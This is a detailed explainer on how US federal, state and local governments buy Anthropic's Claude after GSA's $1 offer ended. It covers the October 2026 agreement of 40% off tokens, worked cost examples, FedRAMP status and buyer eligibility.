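The surviving designation binds only the Defense Department and companies working on its contracts, so it doesn't stop civilian agencies such as the Treasury or HHS from buying Claude. The only ban on civilian agencies was the president's directive, and Lin had permanently barred GSA and the other agencies that had acted on the directive from enforcing it. So by 27 October, neither court's ruling prevented a civilian agreement.

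But no court required GSA to make a new agreement. Lin had left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and GSA could have let the $1 offer expire. Instead, it negotiated a new price with Anthropic, even though the president had said the government would never deal with the company again.

Relations had improved by then, at least outside the Pentagon. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was releasing first for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted news reports from about that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The government's interest in Mythos probably made a new civilian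 agreement easier to reach.

Agencies that buy under the agreement still run some legal risk. As of August, the government was defending the president's directive in court and had refused to agree to a permanent bar on it. If a higher court overturned Lin's ruling and Trump still wanted the ban, agencies could lose Claude as abruptly as HHS did in February.

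## Why did the $1 price end, and what do agencies pay now?

The $1 price was always temporary, and it ended on 31 October 2026 after GSA extended it twice. Agencies now pay for the tokens they use, at a 40% discount. Using Claude to summarise one long file a day for a case worker would cost an agency about $28 a year, while heavy use by a programmer could cost more than $3,000.

### Two extensions

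GSA kept the offer's original closing date of 10 August 2026 when Claude returned after the court order. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a copy of its catalogue from 7 May, lists Claude at "$1 per User" until 10 August. So the offer had returned within about five weeks of GSA's reversal, and GSA was already using the per-user wording that conflicts with its 2025 announcement.

By mid-July, Carahsoft was giving buyers a new closing date of 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year. GSA had already agreed to extend some other OneGov deals and was working on new ones (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in August that GSA was also considering which offers "may not have taken flight so much" (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

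GSA made the second extension on 17 September, less than two weeks before the $1 price would have run out. It changed the date on its website to 31 October and did not immediately answer questions about it, Will reported. (Will called 30 September the original date, but GSA had already moved it once.)

With these extensions, the $1 price lasted another 82 days. When the new financial year began on 1 October, nobody outside the negotiations knew what agencies would pay for Claude in the eleven months after October. GSA announced the new price on Tuesday 27 October, and the $1 price ended that Saturday.

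That was a tight schedule for an agency that wanted uninterrupted access. Carahsoft had told buyers that their access would end on the closing date, along with the offer. If Anthropic enforced this at the end of October, an agency had three full working days to place a new order or lose the tool. A six-figure order normally means inviting competing quotes, which would be hard to finish in that time.

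### OpenAI's September agreement

GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI on 10 September, which gave agencies one clue to what would replace Anthropic's $1 price. Anthropic's agreement the following month closely resembled OpenAI's.

OpenAI gave agencies 50% off token use across its ChatGPT models, including the versions in FedRAMP-authorised environments. The agreement was to run for 27 months from 1 October 2026. It required no minimum order or spending commitment, and agencies could buy from OpenAI directly, from a reseller or through a cloud marketplace. GSA called it the first agreement in the next phase of its AI strategy and referred to it as "AI 2.0".

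OpenAI also waived its access fee of $15 per user per month for government buyers, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Companies that sell AI by the token often charge a fixed fee per user as well. The waiver alone would save an agency with 1,000 staff $180,000 a year. OpenAI also offered some access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform, at half price.

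The agreement was also open to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI said more than a million government employees already had ChatGPT under the earlier deals, and that the new one extended access to about 23 million people.

GSA's catalogue lists further terms that its press release left out, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI must give GSA data on how much agencies use and save, and the two will review progress after a year. GSA also obtained "most-favored pricing protections". Sellers that agree to such a term generally promise not to give comparable customers a lower price. The catalogue summary doesn't define which customers count as comparable, so it's hard to know how much the protection is worth.

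### USAi starts charging, and Google keeps its price

GSA's own platform, USAi, had been free, but at the start of that September GSA put a price on its website, a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". "Passthrough" presumably means GSA charges agencies whatever the AI companies charge GSA for the tokens. GSA did not tell Will how large the platform fee was.

Ryan Palmer, the GSA official who defended the value of USAi, said in October that GSA was still focused on "passing on those OneGov savings", according to Bracken. If GSA passes on the full discount, an agency using Claude through USAi should get the same 40% off but also pay the platform fee. GSA began charging agencies to compare models just as the choice of model started to affect their bills.

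Google instead kept its nominal price of $0.47 per agency for Gemini, but the offer's listed end date has changed several times. GSA announced that the offer would run through 2026, and its May catalogue still gave 31 December as the end date, but by late August GSA was showing 30 September. Google then extended the offer to 15 November, when it expired with no replacement. Two days later, GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Google refused to comment.

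Google also sells cloud computing, which may give it a reason to wait that Anthropic lacks. The same agreement gives agencies 20% off the list price of some of Google's cloud services, and an agency that settles on Gemini might well buy more of them.

On 25 November, GSA listed these prices:

| Product | Price | Price lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
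| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| USAi | Platform fee plus usage costs | No date given |

### Why charge by the token?

When GSA announced the OpenAI agreement, Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said GSA had started the AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Now that agencies were using AI in their regular work, she said, charging them for what they used was "the next logical step".

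An agency that has never used Claude can't know what it is worth, and a nominal price lets it find out at almost no risk. That price can't last once the agency depends on Claude every day, because someone has to pay for the computers that run it.

It is less clear why the regular price should be per token. An agency that uses AI routinely might prefer a fixed annual fee per employee, which is much easier to budget for. Stanton's argument applies equally to Gemini and Grok, but GSA still sells both for less than a dollar. So the sellers' preferences probably mattered at least as much as GSA's theory.

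Anthropic had reason to prefer charging by the token. Anthropic says use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Under the $1 price, the company bore the cost of that growth. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason in its announcement, but it very likely considered it.

Anthropic had also changed how it charged private customers. Until late 2025, a Claude Enterprise account had a higher fee and came with some discounted tokens, according to the software vendor Runbear. Anthropic then lowered the fee and began charging separately for all use. It has stopped offering the older plans to new customers and is moving existing customers to the new pricing as they renew. The October agreement therefore brought the government closer to how other large customers already paid, but with a discount.

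### What the October agreement offers

*Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) cites GSA's 27 October release, which said the discount applies to token use across all Claude models available to the government. Agencies pay only for what they use, with no minimum order or spending commitment. Anthropic estimated that the discounts would save the government $1 billion. The agreement lasts 27 months, like OpenAI's, a figure Constantin takes from Nextgov/FCW, which found it on a GSA website.

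Anthropic and GSA announced a percentage, and an agency needs to know three more things before it can turn that into a budget.

In the material they published, neither GSA nor Anthropic named the price to which the 40% discount applies. It is very likely the price per token that Anthropic publishes for its API, because the company's other government and business charges are based on it. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, the company bills all Claude Enterprise use at API rates. When customers buy through certain cloud marketplaces, Anthropic calculates the bill from the API prices on its website and subtracts any discount.

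The same marketplace rule suggests that an agency's price will rise and fall with Anthropic's list price. Under that rule, Anthropic applies the discount to the price its website shows at the time, though the government's discount may work differently.

So far that would have helped them. About two weeks after the agreement, Anthropic released a new version of its most expensive public model and cut the price by a fifth, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A million input tokens now cost $8 instead of $10, and a million output tokens cost $40 instead of $50. Anthropic made a similar cut to the cheaper Opus line. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, which was online in September, listed Opus 5 at $5 and $25, and its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20.

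A percentage discount protects agencies better than a fixed price if list prices fall. Suppose GSA had locked in 40% off the old Fable price, so that agencies paid $6 per million input tokens until 2029. Three cuts of 20% would bring the list price down to $5.12, and agencies would be paying more than customers without a discount. But Anthropic alone sets the list price, and neither its announcement nor GSA's current listing mentions a ceiling or the kind of most-favoured pricing that GSA obtained from OpenAI. Anthropic could also keep its old prices and charge more for a better model, and agencies might then pay more even with the 40% discount.

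### Is there still a fee for each user?

The remaining unknown is the fee per user, and for many agencies it could matter more than the discount.

Private customers still pay a seat fee of $20 per user per month for Claude Enterprise, plus the cost of the tokens they use. The seat fee covers only access, according to Anthropic's help pages. Anthropic bills it annually, and Runbear puts the minimum at 20 seats.

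OpenAI waived its equivalent fee, but Anthropic did not say whether it still charges one. Several details suggest that it does not. GSA said that agencies pay only for what they use, whereas a seat fee is charged even for an employee who never logs in. A 20-seat minimum would conflict with "no minimum order". Anthropic also said that agencies could use Claude "without a large upfront commitment", which seems inconsistent with charging a year of fees in advance. Finally, GSA lists a platform fee for USAi but only the token discount for Claude.

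However, GSA and OpenAI had both advertised the absence of an access fee seven weeks earlier, and Anthropic would have had good reason to do the same if it charged none. The wording suggests there is no fee, but not clearly enough to base a budget on. An agency should have its written quote confirm whether there is one.

It is unclear how the 40% discount applies to Claude for Government. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic sold the product for $60 per user per month, with usage limits and no charge for tokens, so a discount on tokens would have saved agencies nothing. Anthropic says the discount covers Claude for Government, so presumably it has begun to charge for that product by the token as well, or else it takes 40% off the monthly fee. The second explanation would lower the fee to $36, but it doesn't fit GSA's description of a discount on token use.

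### A worked example

Suppose that the discount does start from the published API price and that there is no seat fee. The cost of using Claude is then:

cost = 0.6 × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input tokens are the text sent to the model, and output tokens are the text it generates. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on each of its current models. The table shows list and discounted prices per million tokens in autumn 2026. A million tokens is about ten claim files of 200 pages each.

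| Model | Input, list | Input, 40% off | Output, list | Output, 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $4.80 | $40 | $24 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $2.40 | $20 | $12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $1.20 | $10 | $6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.60 | $5 | $3 |

A case worker might ask Sonnet 5.5 to summarise one claim file every working day. Each file is 100,000 tokens long, and each summary is 1,000. At list price, reading the file costs 20 cents and writing the summary costs one cent. The 40% discount reduces the total from 21 cents to 12.6 cents, so the agency pays $27.72 over 220 working days.

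A programmer using Opus 5.5 to modernise an old benefits system might have it read five million tokens a day and write 200,000. Coding tools read far more than they write because they return to the same files repeatedly to plan, edit and test. This usage costs $24 a day at list price and $14.40 after the discount, or $3,168 over a year of 220 working days.

The last example is an agency with 1,000 staff, half the size of the imaginary benefits agency in earlier sections. It employs 950 of these case workers and 50 of these programmers.

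| User | Tokens a year (read / written) | List price | Price after 40% off | Price at $1 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case worker | 22 million / 220,000 | $46.20 | $27.72 | $1 |
| Programmer | 1.1 billion / 44 million | $5,280 | $3,168 | $1 |
| Agency of 1,000 | 75.9 billion / 2.4 billion | $307,890 | $184,734 | $1,000 |

If the old price was $1 per agency, as GSA first announced, the agency's bill rises from $1 to $184,734. The usage figures are invented, but any realistic figures would still put the new bill far above $1.

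The comparison slightly overstates the price increase, because the $1 offer didn't include Opus. If the programmers used Sonnet instead, as the old terms required, their usage would cost half as much and the agency would pay about $105,500.

It is fairer to compare the new price with what the agency would have paid without any special offer. At Anthropic's earlier rate of $60 per user per month, Claude for Government would have cost the agency $720,000 a year, and paying by token costs about a quarter of that. All of the saving comes from the case workers, who would each have cost $720 a year under the monthly fee and now cost less than $28. The programmers cost more under the new system, although they might well have hit the usage limits that came with the monthly fee.

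A few details could move these figures a long way:

- **A seat fee.** If Anthropic still charges $20 a month for each user of Claude Enterprise, the agency owes another $240,000 a year. That is more than its whole token bill. For a case worker, the fee would be almost nine times the cost of the tokens.
- **Processing in the United States.** Anthropic adds 10% to the API price when a customer requires it to run the model only on computers in the US. The agency would then pay 66% of the ordinary list price, or about $203,000. It is unclear whether Anthropic applies this surcharge to Claude for Government.
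- **Repeated text.** Anthropic charges much less when the model rereads text that it has recently processed and stored, a technique called caching. On Fable 5.2, a million tokens of stored text cost 20 cents instead of $8. If four-fifths of a programmer's input on that model were stored text, the bill would fall by around 60%.
- **Work that can wait.** In its September price schedule, Anthropic charged half price for batch processing, where software submits many requests and collects the answers later. The agency could summarise its claim files overnight in this way. Each summary would then cost about 6 cents, provided that the 40% also applies to batch prices.

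### Is 50% off a better deal?

Agencies care about what a finished task costs, and they can't compare that from the discounts alone, because OpenAI's 50% and Anthropic's 40% apply to different list prices.

If a task costs *C* at list price with Claude and *R* at list price with ChatGPT, an agency pays 0.6*C* for Claude and 0.5*R* for ChatGPT. Claude is cheaper when 0.6*C* is less than 0.5*R*, that is, when *C* is less than about 83% of *R*.

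The programmer in the example uses $5,280 worth of Claude at list price, for which the agency pays $3,168. If ChatGPT had the same list cost, the agency would pay $2,640 for it, and Claude would be 20% more expensive. If the same work cost more than $6,336 at ChatGPT's list price, Claude would be cheaper despite its smaller discount.

Comparing the two companies' prices per token doesn't show which would cost an agency less. Different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. One may also write more reasoning than another, or need a second attempt to fix a fault in the code. An agency has to run both models on its own work and compare the bills.

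For light users, the seat fee alone could determine which product is cheaper. If Anthropic charges one and OpenAI doesn't, the case worker's use of Claude would cost $267.72 a year, and ChatGPT would be cheaper unless its list cost for the same summaries were more than eleven times Claude's. Until the end of February, Gemini is cheaper than either discounted product, at 47 cents for the whole agency.

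### Bills that are hard to predict

The strongest complaint about the new pricing is that agencies can't tell in advance what they will owe. Wilkinson, citing Gartner and Forrester, wrote that charging by consumption adds a new cost problem without solving the existing one.

Gartner and Forrester both published their warnings before GSA's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic. In June 2026, Gartner predicted that the cost of AI for coding would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. In August, Forrester's Tracy Woo argued that Anthropic's change in pricing had put the risk of heavy use back on customers.

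Gartner's forecast is much higher than the example above. To cost $120,000 a year, the programmer would have to use about 38 times as many tokens. That could happen, because one person can now set several AI agents to work on a large system and leave them running overnight. But it would be a different way of working, and an agency would probably notice the change before the bill was as large as a second salary.

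In the example, programmers are 5% of the staff but account for 86% of the bill, which illustrates Woo's point that a few heavy users drive the cost. If 50 case workers moved into programming jobs, the bill would rise from about $185,000 to $342,000, even though the agency would still have 1,000 employees. The bill would rise by about the same amount if the original 50 programmers switched from Opus to Fable, which costs twice as much per token.

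Ordinary users can't easily judge the cost either. The case worker pays 12.6 cents for a summary, and a short follow-up question can cost nearly as much, because chat software usually sends the earlier conversation, including the file, back to the model with each new question. Ten follow-up questions could therefore add $1.20. If the software stores the file between questions, they add about 12 cents, plus a little for the answers. The case worker would see the same screen in both cases. Gartner has this sort of problem in mind when it complains that sellers don't make clear how they count tokens.

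GSA argues that the new pricing "scales with actual use". That helps an agency that uses Claude very little, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since agencies have trouble forecasting how much they will use.

Unpredictable bills are especially hard for federal agencies. A private company that overspends on tokens can take the money from another budget. But federal officials may not legally commit more money than Congress has provided, so an agency that runs out of tokens in July may have to switch Claude off until the new fiscal year starts in October.

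Neither GSA nor Anthropic announced a spending cap as part of the agreement, so agencies have to set their own usage limits. Anthropic has promised a programme to help agencies use Claude, but did not say whether it would include help with budgeting.

Agencies can at least see what they have spent. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace get a breakdown in Anthropic's own console, although Amazon's cost reports show only a total. That total comes in "Claude Consumption Units", worth one cent each, so the example agency's annual bill would appear as 18,473,400 units. (Anthropic said in October that the government discount would reach cloud providers "in the coming months".)

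The choice of model is probably the most useful control on spending. Moving the 50 programmers from Opus to Sonnet would save the agency $79,200 a year, more than it would save by banning all 950 case workers from using Claude. But the switch might cost more than it saves if Sonnet made more mistakes.

GSA also recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results, but the agency has to choose the group carefully. If it tested Claude only on case workers and multiplied the result by 1,000, it would expect a bill of $27,720, about 15% of what it would owe.

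## Which Claude products and models does the discount cover?

Anthropic says the 40% discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. In late November 2026, only Claude for Government was clearly available to agencies both at the lower price and with FedRAMP authorisation. Claude Enterprise was not yet authorised, and the API was authorised only when agencies bought it through Amazon or Google, where the discount had apparently not started.

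### What an agency can do with each product

Employees can use Claude Enterprise in a web browser, on a phone or in a desktop app. They can chat with it, have it write software, or have it act as an agent that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The $1 offer included Claude Enterprise at launch, but later accounts conflict on whether it continued to. GSA still listed Claude Enterprise in August 2026, while Anthropic and Wilkinson described the offer as one for Claude for Government. Anthropic says the new agreement covers both products.

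By every account, the $1 offer included Claude for Government. Agencies had been able to buy an older version since August 2025, and on 30 September 2026 Anthropic moved the desktop version with Claude Code and Claude Cowork from public testing to general availability. Anthropic has since merged Cowork into the main Claude app, so an agency looking for Cowork by name may not find it.

At the imaginary benefits agency, a case worker could now give Claude a folder of claim files and ask for a memo on each one, and a programmer could use Claude Code to document the old claims system. It is unclear whether agencies on the $1 terms could use these tools in the few months before the offer ended.

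Claude for Government still does less than the commercial product. It works only as a desktop app, with no web or mobile version. *Claude for government*, Anthropic's page for public-sector buyers, tells them not to expect full parity with the commercial product, which is more cautious wording than the October announcement used.

According to that page, Anthropic now sells Claude for Government as prepaid usage, with no fee per user, no minimum number of users and a hard cap on spending. A discount on tokens can therefore apply to the product, which Anthropic used to sell for a monthly fee. The new terms also make Claude for Government safer for an agency's budget than Claude Enterprise, for which Anthropic still advertises a fee per user. When the prepaid balance runs out, the agency has to decide whether to buy more.

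The $1 offer apparently left out the Claude API, which an agency needs to build Claude into its own software. Claude for Government can't replace the API because, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the service doesn't issue the keys that other software needs to send requests to the model.

### Buying a product that has no authorisation

Claude for Government gets its FedRAMP High authorisation through a platform owned by Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, and FedRAMP's public marketplace lists it under Palantir's name. A security officer who searches there for an Anthropic product could easily conclude that the authorisation doesn't exist.

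FedRAMP assesses the cloud service, but the agency still has to secure its own computers. This matters more than usual because Claude for Government stores conversations on the employee's machine and doesn't encrypt them itself. If the agency hasn't encrypted its laptops' disks, a stolen laptop could expose claim files. On a Mac or Linux machine, Claude Code's default settings run its commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files they can change and the websites they can reach. On Windows, the commands run without a sandbox, and the agency relies on its own controls for protection.

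Anthropic is seeking FedRAMP Moderate authorisation for Claude Enterprise through FedRAMP 20x, a newer and more automated route. FedRAMP's marketplace lists the product as "in process", and Anthropic says it has no confirmed timeline.

An agency can still buy Claude Enterprise, because GSA tells buyers that cloud providers must either have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it, and Claude Enterprise is in the process. But without a finished FedRAMP assessment, the agency's officials must do more of the security checking themselves before they approve the product for use. Many would probably restrict it to material that isn't sensitive. The benefits agency could let its press office draft announcements in Claude Enterprise, but it would struggle to justify putting medical files there. Even Moderate authorisation wouldn't be enough for files that the agency had decided need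 High.

Anthropic similarly recommends Claude Enterprise for government work that doesn't require FedRAMP. It says agencies holding criminal justice records or federal tax information typically use Claude for Government or access Claude through a cloud provider.

As a partial substitute for FedRAMP, Claude Enterprise has an outside assessor's attestation that it meets a federal standard for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that the government must still protect. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic told customers on its help page that the product therefore met the requirements for such data. By late November, it was telling them that the attestation is not a government authorisation and that they must judge for themselves whether it is enough. The later wording is the safer guide for a federal buyer.

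The API that Anthropic sells directly has no FedRAMP authorisation either, and Anthropic doesn't mention applying for one. So the API discount is mostly useful for federal software that handles public or low-risk information, such as a tool that answers questions about published rules.

### Buying through Amazon and Google

An agency building its own software has to use Claude through a cloud provider if the software handles sensitive data. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI let customers run Claude and other companies' AI models on Amazon's or Google's computers, and both offer Claude at FedRAMP High. To get that level on Amazon, the agency has to use AWS GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for government work, because Bedrock in Amazon's ordinary US regions supports only Moderate. On Google, it has to use an option called Assured Workloads.

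Buyers can easily choose the wrong product on Amazon's online marketplace, which also sells Claude Enterprise and a version of Anthropic's own API that Amazon bills for. Neither has FedRAMP authorisation, even when bought through Amazon.

When Anthropic announced the agreement, the discount did not yet cover cloud purchases, but the company promised that it would "in the coming months". Four weeks later, Anthropic still had a page telling government customers to expect standard Bedrock or Vertex AI prices. This suggests the cloud discount had not begun, but the evidence is weak because the page doesn't mention the 40% discount for any product. An agency can settle the question by asking its Amazon or Google account team for a written price.

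Neither company gave a reason for the delay. Amazon and Google bill their own customers for Claude, so Anthropic presumably can't lower those bills without changing its arrangements with each company.

Google's OneGov discount on cloud services probably doesn't cover Claude, because it applies only to "first-party" services and Claude is another company's model. Until the new discount arrives, the benefits agency can either build its summary tool on Bedrock at full price or have case workers open Claude for Government separately and pay 40% less for the same tokens. Starting on Bedrock might still be worthwhile for a large project, because the security approval and programming could take months and the token bill would be small during that time.

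Bedrock also has approvals that Claude for Government lacks. The Defense Department grades cloud services by "impact level", and Amazon has approval to run some Claude models in GovCloud at levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified military work. Amazon also offers Claude in its regions for Secret and Top Secret data. These approvals concern the service's security and don't override the supply-chain designation still in effect.

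### Why does GSA list only Claude Enterprise?

GSA's *Buy SI* page lists only "Claude Enterprise" beside the 40% discount, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that the other two products are full price. The choice of product is also odd, since Claude for Government is the one with FedRAMP authorisation.

GSA doesn't explain the entry, but it is most likely a short label. GSA gives each AI company on the page one row and one product name. OpenAI's row, the only one that is easy to check, lists just "ChatGPT Enterprise", although the discount GSA announced covers OpenAI's ChatGPT models more generally.

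The wider reading also fits Anthropic's list of three products and GSA's announcement, which Constantin says covers all Claude models available to the government. A contracting officer still should not order from the label alone, and should first check that the schedule price list or a written quote names the exact product and discount.

### Which models does it include?

The $1 offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet, according to the reseller's terms. The new agreement has no such limit, but it requires that models be "available to the government", and a model may become available in one Claude product before another.

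Agencies already had access to Fable 5.1, for example, well before the October agreement lowered its price. Amazon's cloud business added the model to Bedrock in GovCloud on 1 September 2026 and described it as Anthropic's most capable frontier model (AWS, 2026). Eight days later Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said that it was also in Claude for Government and that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

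Amazon authorises each Claude model in GovCloud separately, so an agency using GovCloud still has to check that the model it wants is on Amazon's current list. When Anthropic first announced the GovCloud approvals, the available models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, according to its *Claude in Amazon Bedrock FedRAMP High*.

Anthropic also classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", which AWS says is subject to additional policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers use it. The retention policy seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that Claude for Government doesn't retain the requests employees send. Anthropic may have made an exception for the government service, but an agency with medical files should get a written answer before turning Fable on.

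Agencies can also keep Fable from some or all of their staff. In Claude for Government, administrators assign each employee a "seat tier", which determines which models that person can use and how much, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators. The benefits agency could give case workers Sonnet and reserve the more expensive models for programmers.

The discount very likely also covers the newer Fable 5.2, since neither GSA nor Anthropic limited the deal to models that existed in October. Agencies using Claude Enterprise or Anthropic's own API should have received the model when private customers did. Claude for Government typically gets new models shortly after their commercial release, but it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 was available there by late November.

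It is less clear whether the discount covers Mythos, because Anthropic restricts who can use it. At least one federal agency has had access. Anthropic says a federal security team used Mythos to find and patch a flaw in about two days, after a human test had missed it the month before. The flaw would have let an attacker take over a critical system. Carlson also said in September that Mythos and Opus would become available in classified environments.

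GSA's wording, read literally, would give 40% off Mythos to any agency that Anthropic allows to use it. But neither GSA nor Anthropic has confirmed this, and the discount doesn't entitle an agency to use the model. OpenAI's agreement is clearer because it specifically includes some access to the company's cybersecurity platform.

It is also unclear whether the discount covers Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that is separate from Claude for Government. These models refuse less often when handling classified material, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Agencies get them through Bedrock, so any discount would probably have to wait for the cloud arrangements.

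### Old and new coverage

| Product or model | $1 offer | October 2026 agreement, as of late November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government (FedRAMP High) | Included | Included |
| Claude Enterprise (FedRAMP Moderate in process) | Included at launch; accounts conflict for 2026 | Included |
| Claude API from Anthropic (no FedRAMP authorisation) | Apparently not included | Included |
| Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI (up to FedRAMP High) | Apparently not included | Promised, but apparently not yet in effect |
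| Haiku and Sonnet | Included | Included |
| Opus and Fable 5.1 | Excluded by the reseller's terms | Included |
| Fable 5.2 | Not yet released | Very likely included, where available |
| Mythos | Excluded by the reseller's terms | Unconfirmed, and access is restricted |
| Claude Gov | Excluded by the reseller's terms | Unconfirmed |

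## Which governments can buy, and until when?

Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments can all buy Claude at the 40% discount until the end of January 2029. The $1 offer was only for federal bodies, so the new agreement covers a much larger group. GSA said its AI agreements had given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools by September 2026. OpenAI counted about 23 million people when it opened its own discount to states and localities.

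Some of the newly eligible governments already used Claude. Utah, for example, had given Claude Code to 34 developers in ten state agencies, according to Anthropic. States have fewer cheap alternatives than federal agencies do. Of the AI models on GSA's *Buy SI* page, they can buy only Claude and ChatGPT. Gemini, at 47 cents, is for federal buyers only, as are Grok and Perplexity.

### How a state orders from a federal contract

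The Multiple Award Schedule is a set of federal contracts, so a state needs permission in federal law to use it. Congress gave that permission for information technology in the E-Government Act of 2002, and GSA began to implement it through *General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation; Federal Supply Schedule Contracts* (2003). The permission is now in section 502(c) of title 40 of the US Code, and GSA calls the scheme the Cooperative Purchasing Program.

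The programme covers only two of the schedule's categories, information technology and security, but a state can still use it to buy Claude.

Under GSA's rules for these buyers, *Use of Federal Supply Schedule Contracts by Eligible Non-Federal Entities*, states don't have to use the schedule and contractors may refuse their orders, although GSA encourages contractors to accept them. Anthropic has advertised the discount to states, so its resellers probably won't refuse state orders routinely. But a reseller might decline a very small order, such as three accounts for a village.

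The buyer must follow both GSA's ordering guidance and its own purchasing law. If the imaginary benefits agency belonged to a state, it would have to check whether state law lets it use another government's contract and whether it must seek competing bids first. The state may also require terms about data or legal liability that the federal contract lacks.

GSA gives the District of Columbia and territorial governments, such as that of the US Virgin Islands, the same access to the schedule as a federal agency. Tribal governments can use cooperative purchasing. A tribe with a self-determination agreement to run services that the federal government would otherwise provide can also order from the rest of the schedule for that work.

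### Universities, schools and hospitals

Public universities and public school districts qualify. The law counts both as part of state or local government, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 40, Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. GSA also lists both in its eligibility tables.

Private universities probably don't qualify. GSA's tables give "a public institution of higher education" as the example, and a private university isn't part of any government. GSA's *School support* lists non-profit colleges among eligible "school communities", but the page covers several programmes, including donations of surplus property, so a college could be eligible for those donations and not for discounted Claude.

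GSA's guidance on charter schools is inconsistent. Its tables exclude them, along with private schools, but its school support page includes those that local school authorities have chartered and operate. A charter school should request a formal eligibility decision from GSA, which it can do by email, before budgeting for the discount.

A hospital that is an arm of state or local government has the same access as that government, according to GSA's *Eligibility Determinations*, an archived page from 2020. A county hospital should therefore qualify, but an ordinary private hospital would not, even if most of its income came from public insurance.

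Some buyers who can use the schedule might not get the discount. Anthropic promised it to "governments" and did not mention schools or hospitals, so those buyers should get the price in writing.

### Congress and the federal courts

Congress and the courts are very likely eligible. GSA lists the Claude discount as open to "all federal" buyers, and the law lets the legislative and judicial branches use the schedule. *Authorities Supporting Use of Federal Supply Schedule Contracts* (2024), a standard clause in schedule contracts, names the Senate and the House of Representatives. GSA's eligibility tables also list the Library of Congress and the US Tax Court.

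The later agreement probably covers all three branches of the federal government, because the $1 offer did, and it would be strange to add town councils and drop Congress without announcing it. A little doubt remains because GSA named all three branches when it announced OpenAI's agreement, but neither its listing for Claude nor Anthropic's announcement does.

### The Defense Department

The Defense Department can't safely rely on the phrase "all federal". The $1 offer excluded the military, and neither GSA nor Anthropic states such an exception for the 40% discount. But the surviving supply-chain designation still restricts Claude in the department's information systems, and being on a price list doesn't lift that restriction.

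The department may therefore qualify for a discount on products it mostly can't use, though there may be exceptions, such as the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos. If the full appeals court strikes down the designation, military offices could presumably order at 40% off without a new agreement, unless GSA's detailed terms exclude them.

### Contractors

A company that an agency hires to build software may need Claude for the work. It can order at the negotiated price for that work only if the agency first decides that this would be in the government's interest and authorises it in writing, according to GSA's answers to common questions about OneGov. A company building the benefits agency's summary tool would need this authorisation, and could not use the discount for its private customers.

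The letter would not get around the designation, which also binds contractors working on Defense Department systems.

State agencies can't pass the discount on in this way, because GSA's rules forbid state and local bodies from transferring their eligibility to a third party, such as a subcontractor. The state would have to buy Claude itself and let the contractor use the state's account, if Anthropic's terms allow that.

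### What does the discount add for California?

California had already negotiated a larger discount. Governor Gavin Newsom announced an agreement with Anthropic at the end of June 2026 that halved the price of Claude for state agencies. The agreement also covers local governments, according to Constantin's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, adds that Anthropic included free training and technical support.

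Some departments were already paying for Claude under other contracts. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, expected many of them to move to the new one, and said that was "very much our intent".

If both discounts apply to the same charges, California gains nothing from the federal one. Claude use that costs $100,000 at list price would cost $50,000 under the state's agreement and $60,000 through GSA. Nobody has suggested that a buyer can combine the two discounts.

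But news reports of the California deal don't specify whether Anthropic halved the price of tokens, the fee per user, or both. It is also unclear whether buyers under the GSA agreement pay a fee per user for Claude Enterprise. The table takes the earlier example of an agency with 1,000 staff that uses $307,890 worth of tokens a year at list price, and adds the ordinary fee of $20 per user per month where one applies.

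| Terms | Seat fees | Tokens | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, half price on both charges | $120,000 | $153,945 | $273,945 |
| California, half price on tokens, no seat fee | $0 | $153,945 | $153,945 |
| GSA, 40% off tokens, full seat fee | $240,000 | $184,734 | $424,734 |
| GSA, 40% off tokens, no seat fee | $0 | $184,734 | $184,734 |

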